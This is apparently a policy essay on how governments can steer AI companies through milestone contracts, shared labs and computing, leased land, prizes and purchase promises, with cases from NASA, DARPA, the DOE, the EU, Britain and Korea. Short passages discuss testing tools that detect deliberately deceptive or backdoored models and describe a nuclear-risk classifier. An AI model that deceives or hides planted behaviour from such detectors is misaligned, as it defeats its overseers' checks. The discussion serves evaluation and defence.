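*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) gives the clearest account of the work. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from military intelligence and logistics to combat. They also agreed to brief officials on how their models performed, advise on the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the Pentagon could share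 test datasets, briefings on threats and missions, and its plans for using AI.

The agreements are real partnerships because each side contributes knowledge that the other would struggle to buy. But many of the tasks are defined as activities rather than results. An official can easily confirm that a company held a seminar or delivered a risk forecast, but judging its quality is much harder. A fixed payment for a briefing rewards the company for holding it, whether or not it is useful.

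Risk forecasting also creates a conflict of interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and emphasise risks that suit them. She would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, because they know things about their next models that no outsider knows, but it should not rely on their answers alone.

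The agreements have been flexible in practice. The Pentagon added deliverables as the work progressed, although the redactions hide what they were. In February 2026, an amendment to OpenAI's agreement allowed company engineers to work inside the military, including with combat commands. OpenAI, Google and xAI all agreed to put their tools on classified networks, while Anthropic refused because of a dispute over military use.

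This is good evidence that an OT can turn a pilot into a working system quickly. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. But adoption does not show that the tools improved decisions or saved money, and the Pentagon's weak tracking of OTs makes both harder to check. It is also unclear whether milestone payments can persuade a frontier developer to do research it would otherwise have skipped, since much of the work under these agreements adapted models the companies already had.

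### NASA's cargo programme

NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme is the most famous success of milestone payments. In 2006, NASA was about to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to send cargo to the International Space Station. It used its own version of an OT to offer fixed payments to companies that would develop rockets and capsules and then own them.

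NASA first chose SpaceX, for $278 million, and a start-up called Rocketplane Kistler, for $207 million. Both companies' milestones covered fundraising as well as engineering. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money, so NASA ended that agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA then used the remaining money to bring in Orbital Sciences, an established space company, for $170 million.

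Both remaining companies delivered cargo to the station, SpaceX in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. They were years late, but NASA did not have to pay their staff while it waited. NASA did pay more than it had first agreed, because after Congress provided extra money it added milestones worth $118 million for each company, mostly for tests that would reduce the risk of failure. That brought SpaceX's total to $396 million and Orbital's to $288 million. SpaceX contributed more than $450 million from private sources, and Orbital also paid for over half of its project.

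In 2011, NASA estimated that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost about $4 billion under a traditional NASA cost-plus programme and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. NASA based these estimates on a cost model that drew on past space projects. SpaceX had spent about $390 million, including $90 million on an earlier, smaller rocket.

The tenfold difference does not measure how much milestone payments save. In NASA's own model, a more commercial approach accounts for about $2.3 billion of the gap. The remaining $1.3 billion could come from SpaceX's unusual efficiency, errors in the model, or the stronger incentives of a fixed payment. A fixed price did not make Boeing as efficient as SpaceX. Boeing accepted a fixed-price NASA contract in 2014 to carry astronauts in its Starliner capsule and had lost about $2 billion on the project by early 2025, though the fixed price protected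 NASA from much of the overrun.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers have an even larger outside market than rocket companies did. SpaceX could use Falcon 9 to launch commercial satellites, so it made sense for private investors to pay for more than half of the work. An AI company could share the cost of a tool for designing materials if it expected to sell that tool to manufacturers. But a model that recognises nuclear secrets has almost no other buyers, so the government should expect to pay nearly all of its cost.

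In AI, however, those outside customers also compete with the government for a frontier developer's engineers. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy in 2008 and badly needed NASA as a customer, and a smaller AI company might need the government just as badly today.

NASA could easily tell whether it had got what it paid for, because a capsule either reached the station with its cargo or did not. Some AI results are almost as easy to test, as long as the model cannot have memorised the answers. An agency could hide known flaws in a piece of software and count how many a model finds, or give a model new experimental data and compare its predictions with the results.

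Safety research is often much harder to test. If a company promises a method for detecting deceptive models, an agency can test it on models that researchers have trained to deceive. Success would be encouraging, but the method might still fail on a model that learned to deceive in some other way. An agency could pay for the test results and for independent attempts to defeat the method, but it should not treat the milestone as proof that the method works on every future model.

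Judging the results also takes expertise. NASA had decades of experience with rockets and could recognise a weak design before launch. The national laboratories know enough about nuclear physics or materials to judge whether an AI tool helps with their work, but few agencies have many people who can judge frontier AI research itself. Specialists from CAISI could help write the tests, although its small budget limits how many projects it could take on.

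NASA was also able to replace a partner that failed, Rocketplane Kistler, because other companies were willing to build rockets for the money. An agency that needs a frontier model has only a few possible partners. It may find more by asking for a specialised tool that a smaller company could build on an existing model.

In addition to the development payments, NASA signed contracts for future cargo deliveries in December 2008, before Falcon 9 had flown, worth $1.6 billion with SpaceX and $1.9 billion with Orbital. These gave the companies a much better reason to invest their own money than the milestones alone. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI companies had high ceilings and small initial commitments, so they offered the possibility of later sales but no comparable guarantee.

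## Sharing research, computing and land

A government can also attract a company by sharing what it already has, such as scientists, supercomputers, data and land. In many of these arrangements, each side does part of a project at its own expense. This costs the government little, but an unpaid company will usually contribute whatever is easiest for it to provide. It may, for example, give new users an existing product rather than move researchers away from its next model.

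### From an MOU to a binding project

After signing an MOU, two organisations usually need another agreement before they can exchange confidential data or start work. A company working with the Energy Department often signs this second agreement with a national laboratory. Contractors run 16 of the department's 17 laboratories, so an MOU signed in Washington does not commit a laboratory's scientists to anything.

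| Agreement | What the two sides commit to | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| MOU | Usually nothing enforceable | Each side covers its own costs |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Keeping each other's information secret | Nobody |
| User agreement | The laboratory gives the company time on a research facility | Usually free if the company publishes its results; otherwise the company pays the full cost |
| CRADA | Both sides do agreed research and divide the rights to the results | Each side covers its own share; the company may also pay the laboratory |
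| Strategic partnership project | The laboratory does research for the company | The company pays the full cost |

The cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is the main tool for joint research. Its statement of work lists each side's tasks and contributions. The company can negotiate an exclusive licence to use the laboratory's inventions in a particular field, while the government keeps the right to use them for its own purposes without paying.

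Suppose a laboratory and an AI company want to build a model that designs battery materials. The laboratory contributes $2 million of experiments and staff time, and the company contributes $3 million of engineering and computing. They do not have to define success in advance, as they would if payments depended on milestones. If the model is useless, each side loses what it put in and cannot recover its losses from the other.

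A CRADA therefore sets stricter obligations for both sides on secrecy and inventions than on results. The company commits to doing certain work but doesn't have to make a discovery, so the arrangement suits open-ended research. The company can usually leave after giving notice, as it can under the Energy Department's milestone agreement.

These agreements can also be slow to negotiate, especially when a company has to settle the same questions with several laboratories. According to slides from the Department of Energy, one of its teams is writing standard terms on intellectual property for "lightweight agreements". Standard terms should help small companies most, because they have fewer lawyers. A frontier developer that wants to protect its model weights will probably still ask for changes.

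### The nuclear-risk classifier

The nuclear-risk classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration is a small example of joint research. Questions about uranium enrichment can come from a student, a journalist or someone who wants a bomb. The agency's experts knew which details were dangerous, but they had no way to monitor conversations with Claude.

The agency had been testing Claude for nuclear risks since 2024. It gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The company announced in August 2025 that the classifier was about 96 percent accurate. It flagged about 95 percent of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

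These results are encouraging but come from a small, artificial test. If 100 of the prompts were harmless, a perfect score on them would still be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, or as many as 30,000 false alarms per million harmless nuclear conversations. Real conversations also differ from test prompts. After Anthropic began using the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, news about the Middle East led it to flag harmless conversations, which the company identified as harmless by reviewing related conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But nobody can measure how many dangerous conversations it misses in real use, because there is no complete list of them.

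The project redirected some of Anthropic's research staff, though probably not many. The company already knew how to build classifiers, and this one protected its own product. An agency that wants a company to do safety work may therefore do best to look for a problem the company already has and cannot solve alone.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a much larger attempt to combine the resources of government and industry. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. His executive order describes AI development as a race for global technological dominance. The Energy Department is building a shared platform that connects its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models.

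The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the order, like any executive order, could assign responsibilities but could not provide new funding or legal authority. The Energy Department set aside $320 million the following month, and 24 outside organisations agreed to help by signing MOUs in December.

Among these organisations, Amazon's cloud business was already building AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, and OpenAI was working with several laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. Radical AI, a New York company that runs a robotic laboratory, had no active project with the Department of Energy. It negotiated changes to its MOU to focus the document on its expertise. The department also announced that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean they do not depend on one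 manufacturer's chips.

In February 2026, the Department of Energy created a consortium to turn this interest into projects. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks, which include finding partners, publicising funding, executing agreements and tracking results. Members can join working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics.

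RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, runs the consortium through a hub called TechWerx. The hub is a partnership intermediary, an organisation that an agency uses to connect companies with its laboratories. This can save a company from approaching 17 laboratories separately. RTI International describes the working groups as a way to form teams that will collaborate under "future project agreements", so members still have to negotiate those agreements before starting a project.

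The Department of Energy also offered $293 million for research teams. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test an idea, while larger teams could get $6 million to $15 million over three years. Scientists submitted more than 5,000 proposals. The department chose 278 projects in July, and further awards brought the total to 297 by October, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

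Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did. Larger teams had to include an industry partner, so this is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it seems. The awards are also too small to attract a frontier developer, though they matter a good deal to university researchers and start-ups.

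The public may also be giving up other research to pay for the mission. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. The amounts were modest at first, but the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of money, datasets and research facilities from more than 15 agencies. If some of these resources would otherwise have supported good research without AI, the mission's benefits have to be large enough to make up for the loss.

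### What companies promised and what has arrived

In July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members of the consortium had committed more than $800 million. The sum covers computing resources and credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and direct funding. The department did not break down the total by category. Unlike direct funding, which a laboratory can spend on anything it needs, credits pay only for one company's services and may cost that company much less than their face value to provide.

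By October, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic committed $150 million over three years, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. More than 60 percent of the total came from Nvidia and AMD, which are mainly chipmakers rather than frontier developers and have an obvious interest in scientists learning to use their hardware.

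The totals are hard to compare. In December, Nvidia put the total at $2.5 billion from 70 partners, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. Nvidia also said it made its own $1 billion commitment in July, but the department's total that month was "more than $800 million". The department may have left out Nvidia's commitment or counted only part of it. Nvidia will deliver its contribution over five years, an average of $200 million a year.

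These figures are promises, and much less is known about what the companies have delivered. Nvidia is involved in more than 170 of the smaller projects and all 14 of the larger ones. It has worked with Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, on a system that cuts some materials research from weeks to days. Another project is building a computer replica of SPARC, an experimental fusion reactor, to guide experiments once the reactor starts. These are signs of real work, but they do not show how much of the promised computing scientists have used. The department could make this much clearer by publishing how much each company delivers every quarter.

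The frontier developers appear to have promised mostly access to existing products. Anthropic's commitment averages $50 million a year, less than seven hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That is a large sum for a university laboratory, but it would not require the company to change its research plans. Scientists who learn to use Claude with donated credits may also become paying customers. Later in October, Anthropic agreed to sell Claude to government bodies at a 40 percent discount, a much smaller concession than its earlier one-dollar offer.

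According to EconoTimes, Gil wants the laboratories to adapt existing models with their own data and expertise, so they do not seem to expect developers to build new frontier models for them. He estimates that about 75 percent of the text and other data that models process for the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers will have to go through open models to keep costs down. This is a sensible way to get useful tools without asking a company for its best researchers, but it means the Genesis Mission provides little evidence about whether a partnership could get those researchers.

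The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give academics computing power, data and models that they could not afford. Nvidia offered $30 million of computing, software and support, Microsoft offered $20 million of cloud credits, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million of credits. By mid-2025, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams with resources from government and industry.

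The pilot helped researchers who would otherwise have had to wait or do smaller experiments. But the companies again supplied existing products, and the researchers chose the questions. Donated credits also make long projects hard to plan, because a company can decline to renew them when its own customers need the capacity. An agency that relies on donations should ask for a minimum amount of computing each year as well as a total value, and keep some money to buy replacement capacity.

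### Who pays for and uses the shared supercomputers

A national laboratory traditionally buys a supercomputer through a competition that can take years. The laboratory then owns the machine and decides who may use it. Under the newer arrangements, companies provide some of the capital in return for a share of the computing power or other benefits.

In October 2025, the Energy Department and AMD announced a $1 billion partnership, funded with public and private money, to provide two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge. An Energy Department official said the department would host the machines, the companies would provide them and cover the capital spending, and both sides would share the computing power. Oak Ridge therefore runs Lux under a lease.

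Suppose a laboratory and a company share a machine that costs $300 million. The laboratory pays $100 million in rent and running costs over the machine's life and gets half of its computing time. The company pays the rest and uses or sells the other half. The laboratory gets a modern machine without paying the full price at the start, and the company gets a site with power and an experienced operator. Both could lose out if they have not agreed who goes first when they need the machine at the same time.

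The arrangement seems to have been quick. Oak Ridge hoped to have Lux operating by July 2026, about nine months after the announcement. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the world ranking at number 14 in November. Amir (2026) described it that month in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. About a year is fast for a large public supercomputer, even if Lux was a few months late. One reason is that Lux uses chips AMD was already selling, so the laboratory did not have to wait for a new design.

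Argonne is working with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle on two machines, Equinox and Solstice. Equinox is planned to have about 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice 100,000. Here too, industry is expected to provide much of the investment. Ian Buck, an Nvidia executive, told GovCIO Media that the machines would be "there for all of the scientists", but it is unclear from this who will own them or how much time Oracle and its customers can use. That share matters more to scientists than the number of chips. If companies took 80 percent of Solstice's time, researchers would have the equivalent of 20,000 chips.

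Energy Secretary Chris Wright has praised the speed of these partnerships, which he described as a chance to "make a business deal that works for industry and government". But the long process he wants to avoid also lets competitors bid and helps the public see whether the price is fair. A laboratory could still move fairly quickly while publishing the main terms of each deal, including the rent, the division of computing time and what happens when the lease ends. It should also check the cost of moving its software to another company's chips, because if that cost is high, the supplier of a cheap first machine could charge much more for the second.

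AMD and Nvidia are supplying products they already sell, although their engineers have to adapt them to the laboratories' needs. The machines could still change what AI companies work on if a frontier developer used them for a joint project. The laboratory would then supply the scarce computing power, and the company would need to contribute only its researchers' time.

### Federal land for private data centres

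The government also owns land where companies might build their own data centres. In July 2025, the Energy Department selected four sites from a list of 16: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. It then invited companies to propose data centres and power plants there. Some of these sites already have strong grid connections and land that would be difficult to use for housing or farming.

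Under the department's plan, developers pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centres. The public receives rent and perhaps jobs and new power supplies, but does not automatically get any computing time. The tenant may be a property developer that rents its buildings to an AI company, in which case the lease would give the government no claim on the AI company's models or staff.

The government could ask for more. President Biden's order of January 2025 would have tied leases on federal sites to strong security and to evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked it that July. An agency could also ask for computing time. Two percent of the capacity of a 500-megawatt data centre would run roughly 5,000 advanced chips for public research.

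A company might accept such a condition if the site let it open a year earlier, but would refuse if private land were available just as quickly. The agency should therefore find out how much time a site saves before deciding what to ask for. It has more freedom to bargain over a lease than over a permit, because a landlord can choose among tenants partly by what they offer.

Like extra electricity, leased land may help a company train more powerful models sooner, but a lease does not by itself redirect the company's research. The case for a lease is much stronger if it comes with security requirements or access for government testers.

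### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union plans to combine public and private money to build AI gigafactories, computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The European Commission has proposed using €20 billion to support up to five of them. In 2025, companies and other groups submitted 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries, but these did not commit them to invest.

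The EU's governments approved the legal basis for gigafactories in January 2026. The EU can pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating countries must at least match that amount. For infrastructure that costs €4 billion, the EU could pay €680 million and the national governments at least €680 million, leaving up to €2.64 billion for private investors.

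The EU's share of the computing time is meant to reflect its share of the investment. In this example, it would have 17 percent of the time, equivalent to 17,000 chips, to give to researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The private owners could sell most of the rest. A fixed share is clearer than a general promise to share a machine, but the public will gain little if the chips are out of date by the time a site opens or if European companies do not want to use them. Both are serious risks because a site of this size takes years to build.

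Europe also has smaller centres called AI factories, which rely mainly on public money. For example, the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, chose the French state-owned company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for the LUMI-AI supercomputer (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). This is closer to an ordinary purchase. The public pays more but has much more control over who uses the machine, which is probably better for researchers whose work has no commercial value.

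A gigafactory depends on private investors who expect a profit, so paying customers will have a strong claim on its computing time. It could help a European developer train a frontier model it could not otherwise afford. For a large American developer, it would be one more place to rent computing power. Neither the public investment nor the access rules would require that developer to share its models or researchers with European governments.

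## Offering prizes and promises to buy

To offer a prize, a government announces a target, such as a program that repairs software without human help, and pays whoever reaches it first or comes closest. It pays only if somebody succeeds, whereas a government that shares a supercomputer or leases out land gives something up even if nothing useful results. In an advance market commitment, the government instead makes a binding promise to buy a future product, so the reward comes through sales.

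Economists call prizes and promises to buy "pull" funding. A grant is "push" funding, because it pays for research before anyone knows the result. Pull funding lets companies choose the method, which is useful when they know much more than officials about what is likely to work. The agency doesn't have to predict which company will succeed or check who worked on the project. But a company that fails gets nothing, whereas milestone payments would have covered some of its early steps.

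A prize suits an agency that wants to find out whether something can be done, or that needs only one copy of the result, such as a program anyone can download. A purchase promise is better for things the agency needs in quantity, such as chips, because the supplier has to invest in manufacturing as well as development.

Either way, the result has to be testable, or companies cannot predict whether they will be paid. They also have to believe the promise. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a chip that only the government wants. The government could then offer a price that barely covers manufacturing, and the company would have to accept it or sell nothing. This is called hold-up, and a company that expects it will not start. A signed contract with money already set aside and an independent judge of the results gives good protection. A minister's speech gives almost no protection, nor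 does a US agency's promise to pay from a budget that Congress has not yet passed.

### How large the reward has to be

A company should invest only if its chance of success, multiplied by its profit on success, at least covers its research cost:

p × V ≥ C

Here p is the chance of winning the reward, C is the cost of the research, and V is what the company earns if it wins, after the cost of making and delivering the product but before the cost of the research. If the research costs $300 million and has a 30 percent chance of success, V must be at least $1 billion. V has to be this much larger than the research cost because the company would lose its $300 million seven times out of ten.

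A purchase promise requires an even larger sum. If each chip costs $6,000 to make and sells for $10,000, the government would have to buy 250,000 chips, for $2.5 billion, to provide $1 billion of profit.

The government has to promise more if a company doubts it will be paid or has to wait for the money. Suppose a certain, immediate payment of $1 billion would be enough. If the company sees only an 80 percent chance that the government will keep its promise, it needs $1.25 billion. If it also has to wait five years and could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, it needs about $2 billion.

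Adding a second competitor also raises the figure, because a company that succeeds may still lose the reward to the other. In the table, each competitor is assumed to have an independent 30 percent chance of success and, if several succeed, an equal chance of receiving the whole reward.

| Competitors | Each one's chance of winning | Profit on success each one needs | Chance that somebody succeeds |
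|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $1 billion | 30% |
| 2 | 25.5% | $1.18 billion | 51% |
| 3 | 21.9% | $1.37 billion | 66% |
| 5 | 16.6% | $1.8 billion | 83% |

If the government leaves the reward at $1 billion, each of two competitors can expect only $255 million for spending $300 million on research, so one of them will probably not compete. Raising the reward gives the government a much better chance of a result, but doubles the profit it should expect to pay out from $300 million to $600 million.

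That may be a good deal if the companies try different methods. If they all use the same method, they may succeed or fail together. If two companies did so, each would need $2 billion, and the chance of a result would still be 30 percent. An agency should therefore find out how different the likely entries are before it pays for more of them.

### What the vaccine commitments can show

The best-documented purchase promise was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies then competed for ten-year contracts to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid a subsidy on top of that price for the first doses.

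The organisers expected countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company's share of the fund matched the share of those doses it agreed to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, so each secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million.

Tying the money to supply was important. If the fund had paid the same subsidy on every dose to anyone who sold one, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still eventually collected the whole $1.5 billion, since a bigger factory would only have brought in the money sooner.

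*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the bargaining between a donor and a supplier and finds that the best design also depends on how close the product is to the market. The main problem is getting someone to do the research when the product is distant, and getting companies to build enough capacity when it is nearly ready. A fund that keeps money back for later suppliers may get lower prices, but it offers less to whoever invents the product first. The pneumococcal fund kept some back, which may have helped to attract the Serum Institute of India. Its vaccine qualified in 2019 at a reported $2 a dose, though it had also received a good deal of push funding.

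Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is much worse than offering too much, because children die if companies refuse. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was better than $2 even if $2 carried only a 4 percent risk of refusal. But both companies later continued to supply doses at $2.90, which suggests that at least one of them would have accepted less from the start. The argument for generosity is weaker for most AI tools, because their benefits are much less well known than a vaccine's.

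By 2018, the pneumococcal vaccine had reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries, and Kremer and colleagues estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. To estimate how much the commitment contributed, they compared the vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which the same organisation bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster, and shortages were less severe. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

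This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines, and the economists had helped to design the commitment. They acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without it. The case also provides very little evidence about invention, because rich countries already had a pneumococcal vaccine in 2007 and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The commitment probably got an existing technology to more people sooner, but that does not show that a similar promise would persuade an AI company to solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

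Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, involved much less certain products. In July 2020, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer took no American government money for development. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he wanted to keep bureaucracy away from the company's scientists.

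Moderna had never brought a product to market when the US government committed up to $955 million to developing and testing its Covid-19 vaccine. In August 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

A week's difference does not show that a purchase promise works faster than development money, especially as Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, also received development funding from its own government. The contrast is more useful as evidence of which companies will accept which offer. The government would have owed Pfizer nothing if its vaccine had failed, but Pfizer sold about $40 billion of medicines a year and could afford to lose its investment. It could also be unusually confident of finding other buyers, because almost every country wanted a Covid-19 vaccine. Moderna needed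 money to get through its trials. Development money also let the government back several vaccines at once, including one from Sanofi and GSK that American regulators never authorised.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the clearest example of an AI prize. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in software without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, according to DARPA (2024).

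The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what the systems should find. Systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and repairing it, with more for speed and accuracy, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that entered. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, reports that seven systems worked on 53 tasks for about 143 hours in the final. Team Atlanta, which drew its engineers from three universities and Samsung Research, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and another security company, Theori, won $1.5 million.

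Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes. DARPA put the cost at about $152 for each successful task. That figure covers only computing and model use during the final, not the prizes or the two years of engineering.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. They repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* adds that the software's maintainers had found and repaired one of the C flaws at the same time. On the planted flaws, however, DARPA found similar success rates in the two languages. Six C flaws are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that even a carefully built test can miss a weakness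 that matters in real use.

DARPA required finalists to release their systems as open-source software, so a hospital or a volunteer programmer could use them for free. The organisers set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got their technology into important real-world software, so the prizes rewarded adoption as well as good scores.

No frontier developer competed, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical advice and $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 for each finalist. This was a sensible way to combine the developers' models with other people's engineering, and it cost the developers very little.

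The contest's technology did not stay ahead for long. Eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Mythos, a general-purpose model that was skilled at hacking. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to build such a model without a prize. The contest still produced free tools for repairing code. But a government should ask whether companies are about to reach its target anyway. If they are, it should reward work they might neglect, such as getting repairs to the volunteers who maintain widely used programs.

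### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

In June 2026, Britain promised to buy new inference chips, which run AI models after training, and set aside £150 million for them. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* required the chips to outperform the state of the art. The government argued that new chip companies struggle to get beyond prototypes without a credible first customer, especially when competing against large established suppliers.

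In December, it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The chips will go into a public supercomputer that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. The first part should start running in early 2028, according to the UK government's *Expression of Interest* (2026).

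This is narrower than the vaccine commitment, which stayed open to any company that later met the standard. Britain has chosen its three suppliers before their chips have been shown to work in the supercomputer, so officials have still had to pick likely winners. That may be unavoidable when a machine's parts have to work together by a set date. The government plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips, which gives other companies a second chance. Raconteur points out that the government's plan does not require the chips to come from British companies.

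The money probably matters less to Fractile than having the customer. An equal share of the contracts would be about £49 million, while the company raised more than £500 million in November at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). A successful installation could persuade cloud companies to place much larger orders. A smaller company might be unable to afford production without the contract.

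The hardest part of the standard is the word "current", because a chip that beats the best of 2026 may be mediocre by early 2028. If the standard stays fixed, Britain could have to buy outdated chips because they pass the test. If it rises with the market, the companies cannot know in advance what performance they must reach. One compromise would be to fix a minimum for payment and add a bonus for beating the best chips on sale at delivery.

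A chip can also be very fast on one model and slow on others, so the test should include work from real users as well as a benchmark the supplier has prepared for. Britain is funding facilities that could help, including £9.8 million for a supercomputer at Durham University where companies can show their hardware on real AI work, according to the UK government's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

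### South Korea's contest for national models

South Korea combines a contest with support for the teams while they compete. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build AI models and planned to eliminate some of them at each stage. The Korea Times (2025) put the government's support at about 200 billion won ($136 million). *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (The Korea Times, 2025) reported that the ministry lent chips to three of the teams and bought data for the project. The ministry also planned to let successful companies call themselves "K-AI" companies.

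The goal was a model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model*. Teams had to design and train their models in Korea. The first round, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company. Naver Cloud failed the independence test because of the weights in its encoder, the part of a model that processes inputs such as images, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

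The ministry then offered a vacant place to new and returning teams. Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they were not interested. People in the industry thought the risks of trying again outweighed the benefits, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Only two groups applied, and the place went to one led by Motif Technologies.

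Motif was eliminated in August, although it had done well on a public index of AI benchmarks. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Mixing the scores makes it harder to win with a model that is good only at benchmarks. It also makes the result harder to predict, and a company that cannot estimate its chance of winning will want a larger reward.

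The three remaining teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, each get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth about 40 billion won, according to Money Today (2026). One advantage of the staged design is that it gives teams computing power early, which start-ups need because they can't train a large model on the hope of a prize in two years. Eliminating teams also lets the government give more computing power to those that are doing well.

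Ranking teams against each other always leaves some in the contest, even if none is good enough. In August, a Korean model scored 47 on an index where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 61, and the ministry wanted more than 57 in the next round. Money Today reported that the gap was large enough for the ministry to consider a major restructuring of the project. With an ordinary prize, the ministry would have owed nothing until a team reached the target. Here it has already spent the money, although the country has gained several new models and more experienced teams.

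The target also changes as new models are released. A team that reaches 95 percent of GPT-5.6's performance will have come close to a model from mid-2026, after OpenAI has released at least two better ones. For a country that mainly wants a model it controls, a fixed standard for Korean-language work in hospitals or government offices might be more useful than a percentage of another model's score.

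### Which needs in AI could have a fair test

A government can specify some AI needs fairly well, provided that the test resembles an attack or a real job more than an exam.

| Need | A possible test | How a product could pass without solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Secure chips | Independent hackers get six months and a cash reward for breaking the chip | It resists the listed attacks but is too slow for anyone to use |
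| Protecting a model from theft | Attackers try to copy a dummy model from a working data centre | Its defences depend on blocking access that researchers need |
| Tools that detect hidden behaviour | The tool examines models in which testers have secretly planted dangerous habits | It recognises how the testers planted the habits |
| Tools that find and repair software flaws | The tool works on programs with flaws known only to the testers | It makes repairs that stop the test but break something else |

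Secure chips are probably the best candidate for a purchase promise. The government needs many of them for its own computers, and some of the improvements are specific. For example, a British design called CHERI builds protection against common memory errors into the processor. Britain already funds secure hardware research through an £18 million programme. A promise to buy 20,000 chips that survive a six-month public attack period would give companies a reason to finish the work, although survival does not prove that a chip is unbreakable.

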